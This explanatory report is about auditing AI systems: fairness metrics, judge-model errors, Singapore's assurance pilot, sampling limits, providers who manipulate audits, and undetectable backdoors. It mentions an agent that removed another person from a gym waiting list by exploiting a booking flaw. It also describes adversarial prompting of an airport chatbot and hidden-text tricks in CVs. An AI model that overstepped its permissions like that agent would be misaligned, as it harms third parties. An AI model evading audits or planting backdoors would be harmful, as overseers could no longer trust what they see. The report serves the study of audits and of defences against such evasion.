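Prakash and colleagues describe the baseline as the closest to parity, but its gap is larger than the race-bias model's on every metric. The index compounds the problem by giving the baseline a perfect 0 by definition. A model that treated both groups identically would get 0.38, which is a Fairness Score of 0.62 out of 1, and rank below the race-bias model. There may be an innocent explanation, such as mislabelled columns or a baseline measured on a different attribute. There is also a slip in the fifth row, where each figure should be twice the one above it according to the paper's own formula.

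Measuring from zero would repair the index, as the last row shows. Until someone makes that change, a provider could improve its score by comparing its model with a baseline that has the same faults. The trial also gives little evidence of whether the tool suits India. Prakash and colleagues argue that caste, region and economic background make fairness testing there distinctive, and COMPAS contains no Indian data on which to test that.

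### Reviews of toolkits

By August 2025, a "plethora" of toolkits and frameworks were promoted as ways to achieve responsible or trustworthy AI, according to *RAIUK Frameworks and Toolkits* (2025). In 2023, the World Privacy Forum warned about harmful metrics, and the UK government quoted this warning in its roadmap. The Forum criticised several methods, including SHAP.

Some of the gaps from that period have closed. Singapore's checklist now covers generative AI, and Moonshot can test applications that AI Verify could not. AI Verify still includes SHAP, which can help a developer find out why a model behaves oddly. But an auditor can't use the SHAP chart to prove that a model is fair, as the career-break example shows.

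In a 2024 study, Ojewale and colleagues surveyed audit tools and interviewed practitioners. They found many tools for evaluating a system but a shortage of tools for discovering harms or getting anyone to act on a finding. All five toolkits in the table are for evaluation, so they help an auditor who already knows what to look for.

### When a second model marks the answers

Software can mark a true-or-false answer without help, but a paragraph of advice is harder to mark. Testers often give the answer to a second language model, called the judge, with an instruction such as "decide whether this reply contradicts the source document", and count the verdicts. Judges are popular because people take a long time to read replies. One person spending a minute on each would need more than four working weeks to read 10,000.

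A judge can miss a bad reply or flag a good one. When failures are rare, the false alarms tend to do more damage to the result. Suppose that 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies are wrong. The judge catches 18 of them, but also flags 5% of the 980 good replies, which is 49. The tester counts 67 failures and reports a rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%:

reported rate = (0.02 × 0.90) + (0.98 × 0.05) = 0.067

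A tester who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

To estimate those error rates, human experts have to mark a sample of the same replies, and a small mistake in the estimate can greatly change the calculated failure rate. If the false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same 6.7% would imply a true failure rate of 3.1%. If it were 6%, the true rate would be 0.8%. Sending the chatbot more questions reduces the sampling error but doesn't solve this problem, because the judge keeps making the same kinds of mistake.

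PwC, an accounting firm that builds judges of this kind, warned in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) that a judge may give biased assessments if it comes from the same family of models as the application. PwC had not observed this in its own work. Two related models could in principle share a misconception, and the judge would then pass errors it should catch.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer for the judge to find. AI Verify Foundation's *HTX x Knovel* (2025), a case study of a Singapore government agency's assistant, found that the models often drew conclusions instead of quoting their sources, and that valuable inferences were hard to tell from hallucinations. If experts can't agree on which is which, a judge's failure rate depends largely on the wording of its instructions.

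### Singapore's pilot

In March and April 2025, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, the trial that became Singapore's sandbox, had 16 firms test applications from 17 organisations, including banks, hospitals and an airport. Every test had to cover the whole application, and the tester had to be independent of the organisations that built or deployed it. Nine applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve had a person in the workflow.

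The pilot barely tested the government's own toolkits, because ten testers ran their own proprietary platforms and the rest used custom scripts and libraries they already had. IMDA hoped to learn from the pilot what to add to Moonshot. Participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks except for content safety, since a standard set of questions can't test whether a bank's chatbot interprets the bank's own documents correctly. Moonshot's questions have the same limitation. Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding or creating suitable test data.

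Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours in total. Testers used a language model as judge for thirteen or fourteen of the applications, usually with human checks. One tester, Fairly AI, examined a real candidate-screening tool. It calculated impact ratios, which compare groups' selection rates, by sex, by race, and by sex and race combined. The combined ratios matter because a tool can treat women fairly on average and still disadvantage women of one race.

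Changi General Hospital's application reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, extracts eight facts, such as the number of polyps, and recommends when the patient should be examined again. In AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the consultancy SoftServe compared the output for about 100 old reports with answers from medical experts. It scored the facts separately from the recommendation and used ordinary code instead of a judge model. SoftServe could use code because the American follow-up guidelines are a set of rules that a programmer can write down.

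SoftServe found that the recommendation was sometimes right even though the facts behind it were wrong. If a large polyp and a high number of polyps both call for an early examination, an application can miscount the polyps, measure the largest one correctly and still give the right advice. The same miscount could harm the next patient, whose polyps are all small. An auditor who checked only the final advice would have missed the miscount, which is the pilot's best argument for giving auditors access to intermediate steps.

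The hospital test had its own weaknesses. SoftServe found that its code left out some unusual cases, and it did not run a planned check of whether the experts' answers were consistent. It also concluded that 100 documents could not capture the variety of real reports. The whole exercise took about 30 hours. The accuracy figures are confidential.

An insurer's public chatbot for road safety was much harder to examine. The testing firm, Verify AI, could see only the chatbot's final replies, without the probabilities behind them or the passages it had looked up. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025), the firm sent 10,000 questions based on the chatbot's 200-page source document, 100,000 on related topics outside it and 50,000 adversarial prompts. Fees for commercial models came to less than £1,000.

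Many of the apparent errors turned out to be refusals, which are merely useless to a driver, while a wrong answer about the rules of the road can be dangerous. A single accuracy score would have hidden this difference. Verify AI also found frequent hallucinations, but had trouble confirming them or finding their cause without the retrieved passages. It judged scoring by a second model unreliable without further safeguards, and checked its model judges statistically against human markers. Its experience shows that an outsider with little access can find failures with few resources, but that explaining them is harder.

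Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about subjects such as check-in and shops. The Paris firm PRISM Eval sent it about 27,000 adversarial prompts (AI Verify Foundation, *AskMax*, 2025). A judge model scored each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps it took to get a harmful reply, but there is no accepted threshold for a public chatbot, so the airport had to interpret the number against its own expectations.

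A second firm, Guardrails AI, simulated about 100 ordinary conversations on each topic. It adjusted its automated judges over three or four rounds until they matched criteria agreed with the airport, then had people check a sample. This was sensible, but it meant the judges measured only whether the chatbot met the airport's own standard. The firm also used the airport's knowledge base both to generate the conversations and to check the replies for hallucinations. If the knowledge base gave the wrong terminal for an airline, the chatbot could repeat the mistake and still pass the hallucination check.

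### Volunteers and private results

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation did not ask to see the test results. That probably made it easier to recruit companies, but as a result the public record shows how the testers worked and not how many applications did badly. The participants had also volunteered, so even full results from these 17 would probably make AI applications in general look better than they are.

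The pilot had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether outside testing prevents harm. For that, IMDA would have needed to count errors or complaints over the following months in both the tested applications and similar ones without outside testing. Participants wanted standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system, but the airport's two testers looked for different faults, so their results couldn't show how close the industry is to that goal. An official involved in the pilot told The Straits Times that the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust", and the case studies contain no evidence to the contrary.

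The permanent sandbox has kept much of this design. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 13 new case studies under 2026, including ones on an AI hiring agent, a chatbot for children and a legal search engine. Participants must publish a case study, but the sandbox's official overview exempts the actual test results. Participants can also avoid any involvement by regulators. Deployers choose their tester through commercial discussions and pay the fee, though IMDA has been working towards covering part of it. This creates the same conflict of interest as in other audits that the audited company pays for, and outsiders can't see the results that would show whether it affected a test.

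Three organisations from the pilot, Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and NCS, came back with different projects, which suggests that they found the pilot worthwhile. Retesting the original applications would have been more informative, because it could have shown whether the first test led to lasting improvements.

### Testing agents

AI agents are harder to test than chatbots because they take actions. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), two other government agencies and Google ran a four-month trial of agents that operate a computer much as a person does. CSA published the results in *AI Agents* in May 2026. The agents checked government websites for faults, tested the safety of chatbots and guided people through applications for social assistance.

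For the website check, the organisers planted faults such as inactive pages and filler text, and the agent found them. This is a good method because the right answer is known in advance. But CSA's summary doesn't include the number of planted faults or false alarms, so readers can't compare the agent with a human tester or a simple script. CSA described the chatbot tests as "reliable" and also "not entirely error free", but gave no error rate. It reported that the agent could guide social assistance applicants through complex forms, but not whether more people received the right help. Google co-led the trial and has a commercial interest in agents, so the missing figures matter more.

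On 14 October 2026 IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents. The kit covers both an agent's result and the steps that led to it, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026). A tester examines which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided and whether it stayed within its permissions. Government agencies and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI advised on the kit.

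An incident Chee reports shows why the steps matter. A user in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent had pursued the booking might have found no problem.

There is no evidence yet on how many such actions testers catch with the kit, because it is too new. Testers will also depend on activity logs, which the deployer normally controls. In the 2025 pilot, four of the 17 test projects already had problems because they lacked detailed records from inside the application. If the gym customer's agent had logged only the final booking, an auditor could have confirmed the booking but would have had no record of the change to the waiting list.

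## What the statistics of sampling allow an auditor to conclude

Even if the logs are complete, the provider is honest and the system never changes, an auditor with black-box access sees only a sample of what the system does. How much the auditor can infer about the far larger number of untested cases depends mainly on how many cases they tested and how they chose them.

### When every test comes back clean

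Say the hiring tool misreads some applications and wrongly rejects them. An auditor draws 3,000 applications at random, checks each decision by hand and finds no such failure. Let p be the unknown share of applications on which the tool fails. One test comes back clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all come back clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants the largest p at which a clean run would still have a 5% chance of happening:

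(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

For 3,000 clean tests the limit is 0.1%, or 1,000 out of a million applications. The auditor has found no evidence that the tool wrongly rejects anyone, but the results are compatible with up to 1,000 wrongful rejections a year.

| Clean random tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million applications |
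|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Most testers in Singapore's pilot used a few hundred cases, so even a perfect result could not have ruled out a failure rate of around 1%. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% at 95% confidence, and a single failure would raise it to about 0.16%.

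Drug regulators rely on the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, says the rule also works for subgroups. If only 60 of the 3,000 applications came from people with a disability, the limit for that group is 3/60, or 5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical guide, advises readers of a trial with no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. An AI auditor should ask the same about the judge model. If it misses half of all failures, 3,000 clean verdicts count as only 1,500 clean tests, and the limit doubles to 0.2%.

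A cleverer procedure would not help much. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) deals with a fixed pool of items that a system has left out, such as the 800,000 applications the hiring tool rejects each year. If an auditor checks about 3,000 of them at random and finds every rejection correct, they can certify with 95% confidence that fewer than 800 of the 800,000 were wrong. The paper proves that any procedure with the same guarantee needs at least a fixed fraction of that many checks.

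The gap between testing and use is widest for language models, which may answer billions of queries a day. If a chatbot fails on one query in 100,000, an auditor who sends 3,000 random queries will see no failure 97% of the time, yet a million users' queries will produce about ten. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from each test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 500 attempts usually looks harmless when tried once, so they estimate each query's probability of producing a harmful answer instead of recording whether a single attempt did. They then take the ten highest probabilities in the test set, fit a line to how the highest values rise with the number of queries, and extend it to the scale of deployment.

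When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but an auditor checking a system against a pass mark would often need more precision. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones. In most of their experiments, the researchers read output probabilities directly from the model because estimating them by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. An auditor who sees only the model's text would have to estimate them by sampling.

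For some properties, the number of samples an auditor needs grows even faster as systems improve. One is calibration: a calibrated model that reports 90% confidence, for example, is right 90% of the time. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that the number of samples needed to check calibration grows at least as fast as the square of 1/(error rate), provided the auditor tightens the tolerance in proportion to the error rate. The auditor would need about a hundred times as many samples for a model with a tenth of the errors. Under the 3/n rule, ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes only ten times as many.

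### How precisely a sample measures a gap

A sample gives only an estimate of each group's selection rate, and so of the demographic parity gap between them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formula for the uncertainty in a difference between two language models' test scores. The same arithmetic applies to men and women:

standard error = √( r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ )

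Here r₁ and r₂ are the selection rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The estimated gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that covers the true gap in 95% of repeated samples. With both rates near one half and 1,000 applicants per group, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or about 4.4 percentage points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to one point requires about 19,200 applicants per group.

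The hiring tool advances 22% of men and 18% of women. A sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women gives a margin of 3.5 points, slightly narrower than it would be for rates near one half, so an auditor who observes this four-point gap can say only that the true gap is probably between 0.5 and 7.5 points. If company policy allows a gap of up to two points, the auditor can't tell whether the tool passes. If the true gap is four points, the auditor would need about 6,300 men and 6,300 women to have an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds two. Sampling more men does little to make up for a shortage of women, and a sample of 10,000 men and 500 women has the same 3.5-point margin as 1,000 of each.

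If an employer hands over its records for all of last year's million applications, the auditor can count that year's results without sampling error. There is still some sampling error, though much less, in estimating how the tool would treat similar applicants in future. According to the news site Executive Gov, NIST, the American standards institute, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of AI benchmark questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions.

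All of these figures assume independent tests, but test-writers often break this assumption by producing many variants of one case. Miller found that for a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence, which is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the sample. In the worst case, 3,000 CVs made from 30 templates provide only as much information as 30 independent tests, and the failure rate could be as high as about 10% even if the auditor finds no failures.

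Dependence can also reduce the margin of error. Suppose the auditor submits the same 1,000 CVs twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The tool advances 45 of them only under the man's name and 5 only under the woman's. The difference is again four points, but the margin is now 1.4 points instead of 3.5 because each CV is compared with itself. However, the auditor has now measured only the effect of the name on otherwise identical applications. Real male and female applicants differ in other ways, and the tool may respond to those differences too.

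### Estimating a rate and searching for failures

The limits and margins above hold only for the population from which the auditor drew the sample. Ajarra and Basu (2026) point out in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* that the gap depends on the people who apply as well as on the model. Suppose a tool advances 40% of applicants for warehouse jobs and 10% of applicants for office jobs, regardless of sex. At an employer where 40% of male applicants but only 27% of female applicants apply for warehouse jobs, the tool advances 22% of men and 18% of women. At an employer where those proportions are equal, the same tool has no gap. An auditor who measured the gap at one employer would therefore be wrong to report it as a property of the tool.

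A red-teamer chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random, so the success rate of the attacks is not the tool's failure rate. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 CVs with a line of hidden text score 100. That 4% applies only to the red-teamer's own CVs. Among ordinary applicants, the trick might appear in one application in a million, or in one in twenty if a careers website has recommended it. If a red-teamer tries 3,000 attacks and none succeed, the 3/n limit still doesn't apply, because the attacks were not drawn at random from real applications.

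Software can automate the search for subgroups on which a system fails. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes an auditor that retrains a small model after each round to predict where the system performs worst, and concentrates its tests there. Its limit on false alarms stays valid throughout. However, if the auditor has no real data and must generate inputs, the failing subgroup it finds may be rarer in real life than the smallest group the audit was meant to protect.

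The two kinds of test work well in sequence. Once the red-teamer has found the hidden-text trick, the auditor can look for hidden text in a random sample of last year's applications, or in all of them, and report how often it occurred.

### Subgroups

An auditor who compares men with women, and then one race with another, can still miss serious discrimination. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts all black men and all white women and rejects everyone else. If black men, black women, white men and white women apply in equal numbers, the classifier accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so neither comparison shows a gap even though it rejects every black woman and every white man.

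Such a pattern can arise without anyone designing it. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments in which common methods for reducing bias often equalised results for each trait separately but left substantial gaps for combinations of traits.

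Ten yes-or-no traits produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or 59,049 groups if a group may leave some traits open, as "women with a disability" does. If a million applicants were spread evenly over the 1,024 combinations, each would contain about 977 people, and the auditor could measure a selection rate of 20% to within 2.5 percentage points. A sample of 2,000 would have about two people per combination. Even if the tool treated all 1,024 groups identically, an auditor who tested each at the usual 5% level would expect to flag about 51 by chance. Holding the chance of any false alarm to 5% makes every confidence interval roughly twice as wide, so the auditor needs about four times as much data for the same precision.

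Kearns and colleagues reduce the amount of data an audit needs by weighting each group by its size. They multiply the difference between a group's selection rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and require that the product not exceed a limit. The data needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of traits instead of the number of combinations, but small groups get little protection. With an overall selection rate of 20% and a limit of 0.01, a tool could reject every member of a group that made up 5% of applicants and still pass.

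Even with enough data, finding the worst-treated subgroup can take too much computation. Kearns and colleagues proved that the task is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a problem in which a program has to find a simple rule that predicts labels somewhat better than guessing. The two are related because if a tool treats a subgroup differently, membership of that subgroup helps to predict the tool's decisions. Because weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, under standard assumptions there are populations for which no algorithm can reliably find the unfair subgroup in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), even if the subgroups are just combinations of yes-or-no traits.

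This theorem matters less with ten traits, because a computer can check all 59,049 groups. With 50 traits there are more than a thousand trillion full combinations, so the auditor has to use shortcuts. Kearns and colleagues successfully used simple regression methods on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. An auditor who finds a badly treated subgroup with a shortcut can confirm it by calculating that group's selection rate on fresh data, but finding none doesn't show that none exists.

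### Choosing more informative queries

Random sampling does not use what the auditor already knows about the tool. Suppose the auditor knows that the tool advances everyone above some cut-off between 0 and 40 years' experience. The auditor can query the tool about an applicant with 20 years, then one with 10 or 30 depending on the result, and find the cut-off to within a year in six queries. If the auditor also has the experience of all the applicants, they can then closely estimate the gap without more queries.

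*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) extends this idea to other kinds of model. The auditor starts with every model the provider might have built and discards those that contradict the answers so far. The auditor chooses each new query to narrow the range of gaps among the remaining models, and stops when those models all have nearly the same gap. This method requires the auditor to know which family the model belongs to and how applicants' characteristics are distributed.

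The reduction in queries depends on how simple that family is. Random sampling takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the error the auditor will accept, so an error of one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 queries. For a linear scoring formula with d inputs and bell-curve populations, Yan and Zhang's method takes a number of queries that grows roughly with d or with 1/ε², whichever is smaller. A formula with 20 inputs therefore takes far fewer queries than random sampling would at that error. They also proved that for sufficiently complicated families, in some cases no method can do much better than random sampling. A neural network that reads free-text CVs looks much more like the complicated case.

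*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to language models by giving up the guarantee. The auditor trains two small stand-in models to match the answers received so far. One makes the group difference as large as is consistent with those answers, and the other makes it as small. The auditor then sends the queries on which the stand-ins' answers differ most.

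The researchers measure the difference in ranking quality between two groups. Within each group, they calculate how often the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (the AUROC), then subtract one group's score from the other's. They first tested their method on a hate-speech detector they had deliberately biased. The method needed 144 queries on average to bring the error below 0.02, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. On GPT-4.1-mini, which scored short biographies for occupation, the method needed 340 queries and random sampling needed 1,748. With a looser tolerance of 0.05, the gap on GPT-4.1-mini shrank to 148 against 212.

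The 41-fold figure is probably near the top of what an auditor could expect. The biased detector and the stand-ins came from the same family of models, and the figure for balanced sampling was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1,268 to 7,652. The researchers also knew the true gap, so they could see when the error had fallen far enough. A real auditor would have to use the interval between the two stand-ins to decide when to stop. That interval contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech detector but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, and Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating it as a guarantee when the stand-ins and the audited model have different designs. The method also needs correct labels and group membership for the cases it uses, and substantial computing.

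Hartmann and colleagues warn that their interval is a "certificate" for at most one metric, on one set of data, at one moment and under the method's assumptions. A model could have a narrow interval around a small gap and still do substantial harm.

Ajarra and Basu's method handles several groups at once and looks for the largest gap between any two. Their auditor learns a function, called a bias probe, that compares how the model treats people from different groups, without reconstructing the whole model. The probe also shows where among the applicants the disparity is concentrated and which group it favours, which is more useful to an employer than a single number. In their analysis, the number of queries grows at most with 1/ε, instead of 1/ε², multiplied by a measure of how complicated the possible comparisons are. They also proved that the number can't fall much below that complexity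 measure, so auditing a simple tool again takes few queries, but auditing a complicated one may take many.

### Testing by betting

Auditors of a deployed system often receive decisions one at a time and want to raise the alarm as soon as there is enough evidence. Ordinary tests don't allow this, because repeating them increases the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who runs a new test at the 5% significance level every month on a perfectly fair tool has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

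Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve the problem with an imaginary gambler who bets that the tool is unfair. The gambler starts with £1. For each pair of applicants, one man and one woman, the gambler's wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result))

A result is 1 if the applicant advances and 0 if not, and λ is the stake, which the gambler sets before seeing the pair. With λ = 0.5, wealth grows by half if only the man advances, falls by half if only the woman does, and otherwise stays the same. A negative stake is a bet that the tool favours women. If the tool selects both groups at the same rate, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, by a theorem known as Ville's inequality. The auditor can therefore check after every pair, stop once the gambler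 reaches £20, and still have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

A gambler who knew the best stake from the start would typically need about 1,200 pairs to detect the hiring tool's four-point gap. A real gambler has to learn the stake from earlier results and needs more. Halving the gap more than quadruples the number of pairs needed. An auditor can set the bets to tolerate gaps of up to two points, but this increases the number of pairs about as much as halving the gap would.

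The auditor can also use decisions collected for another purpose, such as a quality check that covered some regions more heavily than others. Chugg and colleagues reweight each decision to correct for the uneven selection. To do this, the auditor must know the odds of selection, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of being selected. In their experiments on credit, census and insurance data, betting kept false alarms within the limit and was usually faster than repeated conventional tests with a proper correction. Uncorrected repeated tests were occasionally faster than betting, but only with a very high rate of false alarms.

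If the gambler never reaches £20, the tool may still be unfair, because the gap may be too small to detect yet or may affect a subgroup that no bet has covered. Auditors can run a separate game for each comparison between groups, but they then have to multiply the £20 threshold by the number of games.

### The choice of metric

More data and better queries reduce the margin of error for whatever the auditor chose to measure. With all one million applications, the margin on the hiring tool's gap shrinks to less than 0.2 points. But even a precise estimate of the gap does not account for applicants' qualifications or what recruiters do with the scores.

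The ranking measure in Hartmann and colleagues' experiments can fail more severely. If the hiring tool scores every suitable man above every unsuitable man, and every suitable woman above every unsuitable woman, it has a perfect ranking score for both groups, and the difference between them is zero. The same tool could still give every woman fewer than 60 points, so that no woman would reach a recruiter. An auditor with a few thousand random queries could establish the zero difference very precisely and pass the tool. Comparing selection rates, as New York's rules require, would reveal the problem almost immediately.

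## What theory says when the provider may cheat or change the system

The sampling results depend on the hiring tool treating an auditor's test applications exactly as it treats real ones, and on the provider not changing the tool afterwards. If the tool treats test applications differently, even a very large sample may not show how it treats real applicants. A later change to the tool may mean that the finding is out of date by the time people read it.

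### Different answers for the auditor

Providers often know when an audit is under way, because the auditor announces it, uses a special account or sends all the test cases at once. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from advertising. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public ad library. Meta then ran those searches itself and deleted the advertisements that came up, so the regulators' searches made its policing look more thorough than it was.

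The hiring tool's provider could similarly change a few decisions before returning them to the auditor. The auditor can't detect this from the decisions alone, because a tool that really treated men and women that way would have returned the same ones.

A provider needs surprisingly few changes. Suppose the auditor submits applications from 200 men and 200 women. Changing one man's result moves the men's selection rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point, so two changes remove a full point from the gap. In general:

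changes needed ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

The hiring tool has a four-point gap between men and women, and the company rule permits two. In a sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the provider would have to change 20 decisions to bring the gap within the limit. If the sample included only 100 women, two changes could be enough.

One defence is to include applications whose real outcomes the auditor already knows, perhaps because the applicants shared their rejection letters. If the provider changes 1% of the answers and can't recognise these applications, each has a 1% chance of exposing it. With 50 of them, the auditor would catch the provider about 40% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor needs about 300 such applications, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule.

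Known outcomes are hard to collect, so *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the auditor's own knowledge of the task. The auditor gathers a set of applications and labels each with the correct decision. If the provider's answers contain more errors than a competent tool would make, the auditor has reason to suspect tampering. The auditor has to keep the labels secret, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider who knows the auditor's standard can meet it and look fair whenever some set of answers does both.

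Secrecy doesn't solve the problem when honest tools also make many errors. Suppose the auditor tolerates disagreement with 15% of the labels because good tools disagree that often. If this tool disagrees with 12%, changing 20 of 2,000 decisions raises the figure to 13% at most, so the provider passes both checks. A sample ten times as large would require 200 changes, which is still 1% of the answers. In simulations, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, and that in three of four settings some unfairness stayed hidden even with large audit budgets.

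The analysis also shows that if an auditor chooses labels with no gap between the groups, the check never catches a provider who makes the fewest changes needed to look fair. Those changes bring the answers closer to the auditor's labels, so the tampered answers look more accurate than the honest ones.

A 2026 protocol by Godinot and colleagues hides from the provider which answers the auditor will use. The auditor and provider agree on a large set of applications, say 10,000. The provider runs the tool on all of them and sends the auditor a commitment, a short code computed from the answers that doesn't reveal them but would expose any later change. The auditor then fetches 2,000 answers by private information retrieval, an encryption technique for looking up an entry in a database without the owner learning which one. This adds little computation: in their timings, a lookup took about a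 millisecond in a database large enough for a million yes-or-no answers.

The provider can still falsify answers throughout the 10,000, but it can't predict how the random sample will turn out, so it has to make extra changes to be confident of passing. Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of catching a provider that wants to hide half its gap from an auditor with 50 known outcomes. The chance rose from 20% in an ordinary audit to 36% for a gender gap in credit data, and from 68% to 90% for a racial gap in the COMPAS data. For a small gap between languages in hate-speech data, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

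These improvements depend on the provider being cautious. In the calculations, the provider removes the whole gap to be safe, whereas in an ordinary audit it would need to remove only half. A provider willing to accept roughly even odds of passing could stop at the permitted gap and change about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit. The auditor would then be no more likely to catch it.

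Auditors can cheat too. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of auditors who pool their counts without sharing the underlying cases. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, two others who colluded with the provider could make a model with a 23-point gap appear fair. The proposed defence gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent from round to round. It assumes the provider can't distinguish the auditors' queries from ordinary traffic.

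### Switching models after the audit

A provider could also answer every question honestly, then switch to another model after the auditor leaves. If the auditor might repeat the old questions, the new model has to give the same answers to them, but it can answer any other question differently. Yan and Zhang, in their work on active auditing, called an audit manipulation-proof if every model the provider could switch to in this way would have nearly the same gap as the original.

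For a simple scoring formula, well-chosen questions can restrict the provider's options. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that this advantage disappears when the provider's type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions. The range of gaps that remain possible is then:

range = 2 − (share of all men audited + share of all women audited)

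The gap is signed here, so it runs from −1, when all the women and none of the men advance, to +1, when the reverse happens. If the auditor tests 1,500 of the half million men and 1,500 of the half million women, the width of the range of possible gaps shrinks from 2 to 1.994. That width depends on how many people are tested in each group, not on which people they are or what the tool decides about them. Choosing carefully whom to test therefore can't narrow the range more than random sampling with the same numbers.

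No real model can produce every possible pattern, but Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can memorise arbitrary answers for the audited cases while accurately following a different rule on other cases. Many large models can do something close to this. In Godinot and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, the range was generally wider for more flexible models.

The theorem concerns guarantees about a later model, so a random sample still measures the current model's gap as precisely as before. The worst replacement the theorem allows would advance every unaudited man and no unaudited woman, and anyone could discover this by submitting thirty new applications. An auditor can therefore draw new random cases after each release, although this fails if the provider recognises them. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should have more than black-box access.

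### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find

Even an auditor with more access may not find a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. For example, a hiring tool could treat ordinary applicants normally but advance anyone whose application contained a slight change that only the backdoor's owner knew how to make. Random tests would miss the backdoor because ordinary applications almost never contain the trigger.

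Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that there are backdoors no efficient (polynomial-time) test can detect, including tests that nobody has invented yet. The proof has two parts, which differ in the auditor's access and in the cryptographic assumptions.

| Auditor's access | Models covered | Assumption | What no efficient test can do |
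|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | Nobody can forge secure digital signatures | Find even one input on which the altered and original models differ |
| White-box, with the training data | Classifiers built on random Fourier features, an older machine-learning method | A problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard | Tell an altered model from an honestly trained one |
| White-box, with the training data | Neural networks with one hidden layer of random features | Finding certain faint patterns in random data is hard (sparse PCA, or the related planted clique problem) | Tell an altered model from an honestly trained one |

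Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers have good reasons to believe them. Digital signatures already protect software updates and bank transactions, so a general method of forging them would cause much wider harm than a failed AI audit.

Because of this theorem, an auditor who tests a finished model from an untrusted provider can report that the tests found no backdoor, but can't certify that none exists. The auditor also can't certify that the model is robust, meaning that it resists small malicious changes to its input. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a model could be indistinguishable from a perfectly robust one even though someone with the secret key could change its decision on every input.

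The theorem shows that a skilled provider could plant such a backdoor, but not how common these backdoors are or how many providers have the skill or motive. The white-box results also cover only two fairly simple kinds of model, so they don't show that an auditor with full access to a modern language model would be equally helpless.

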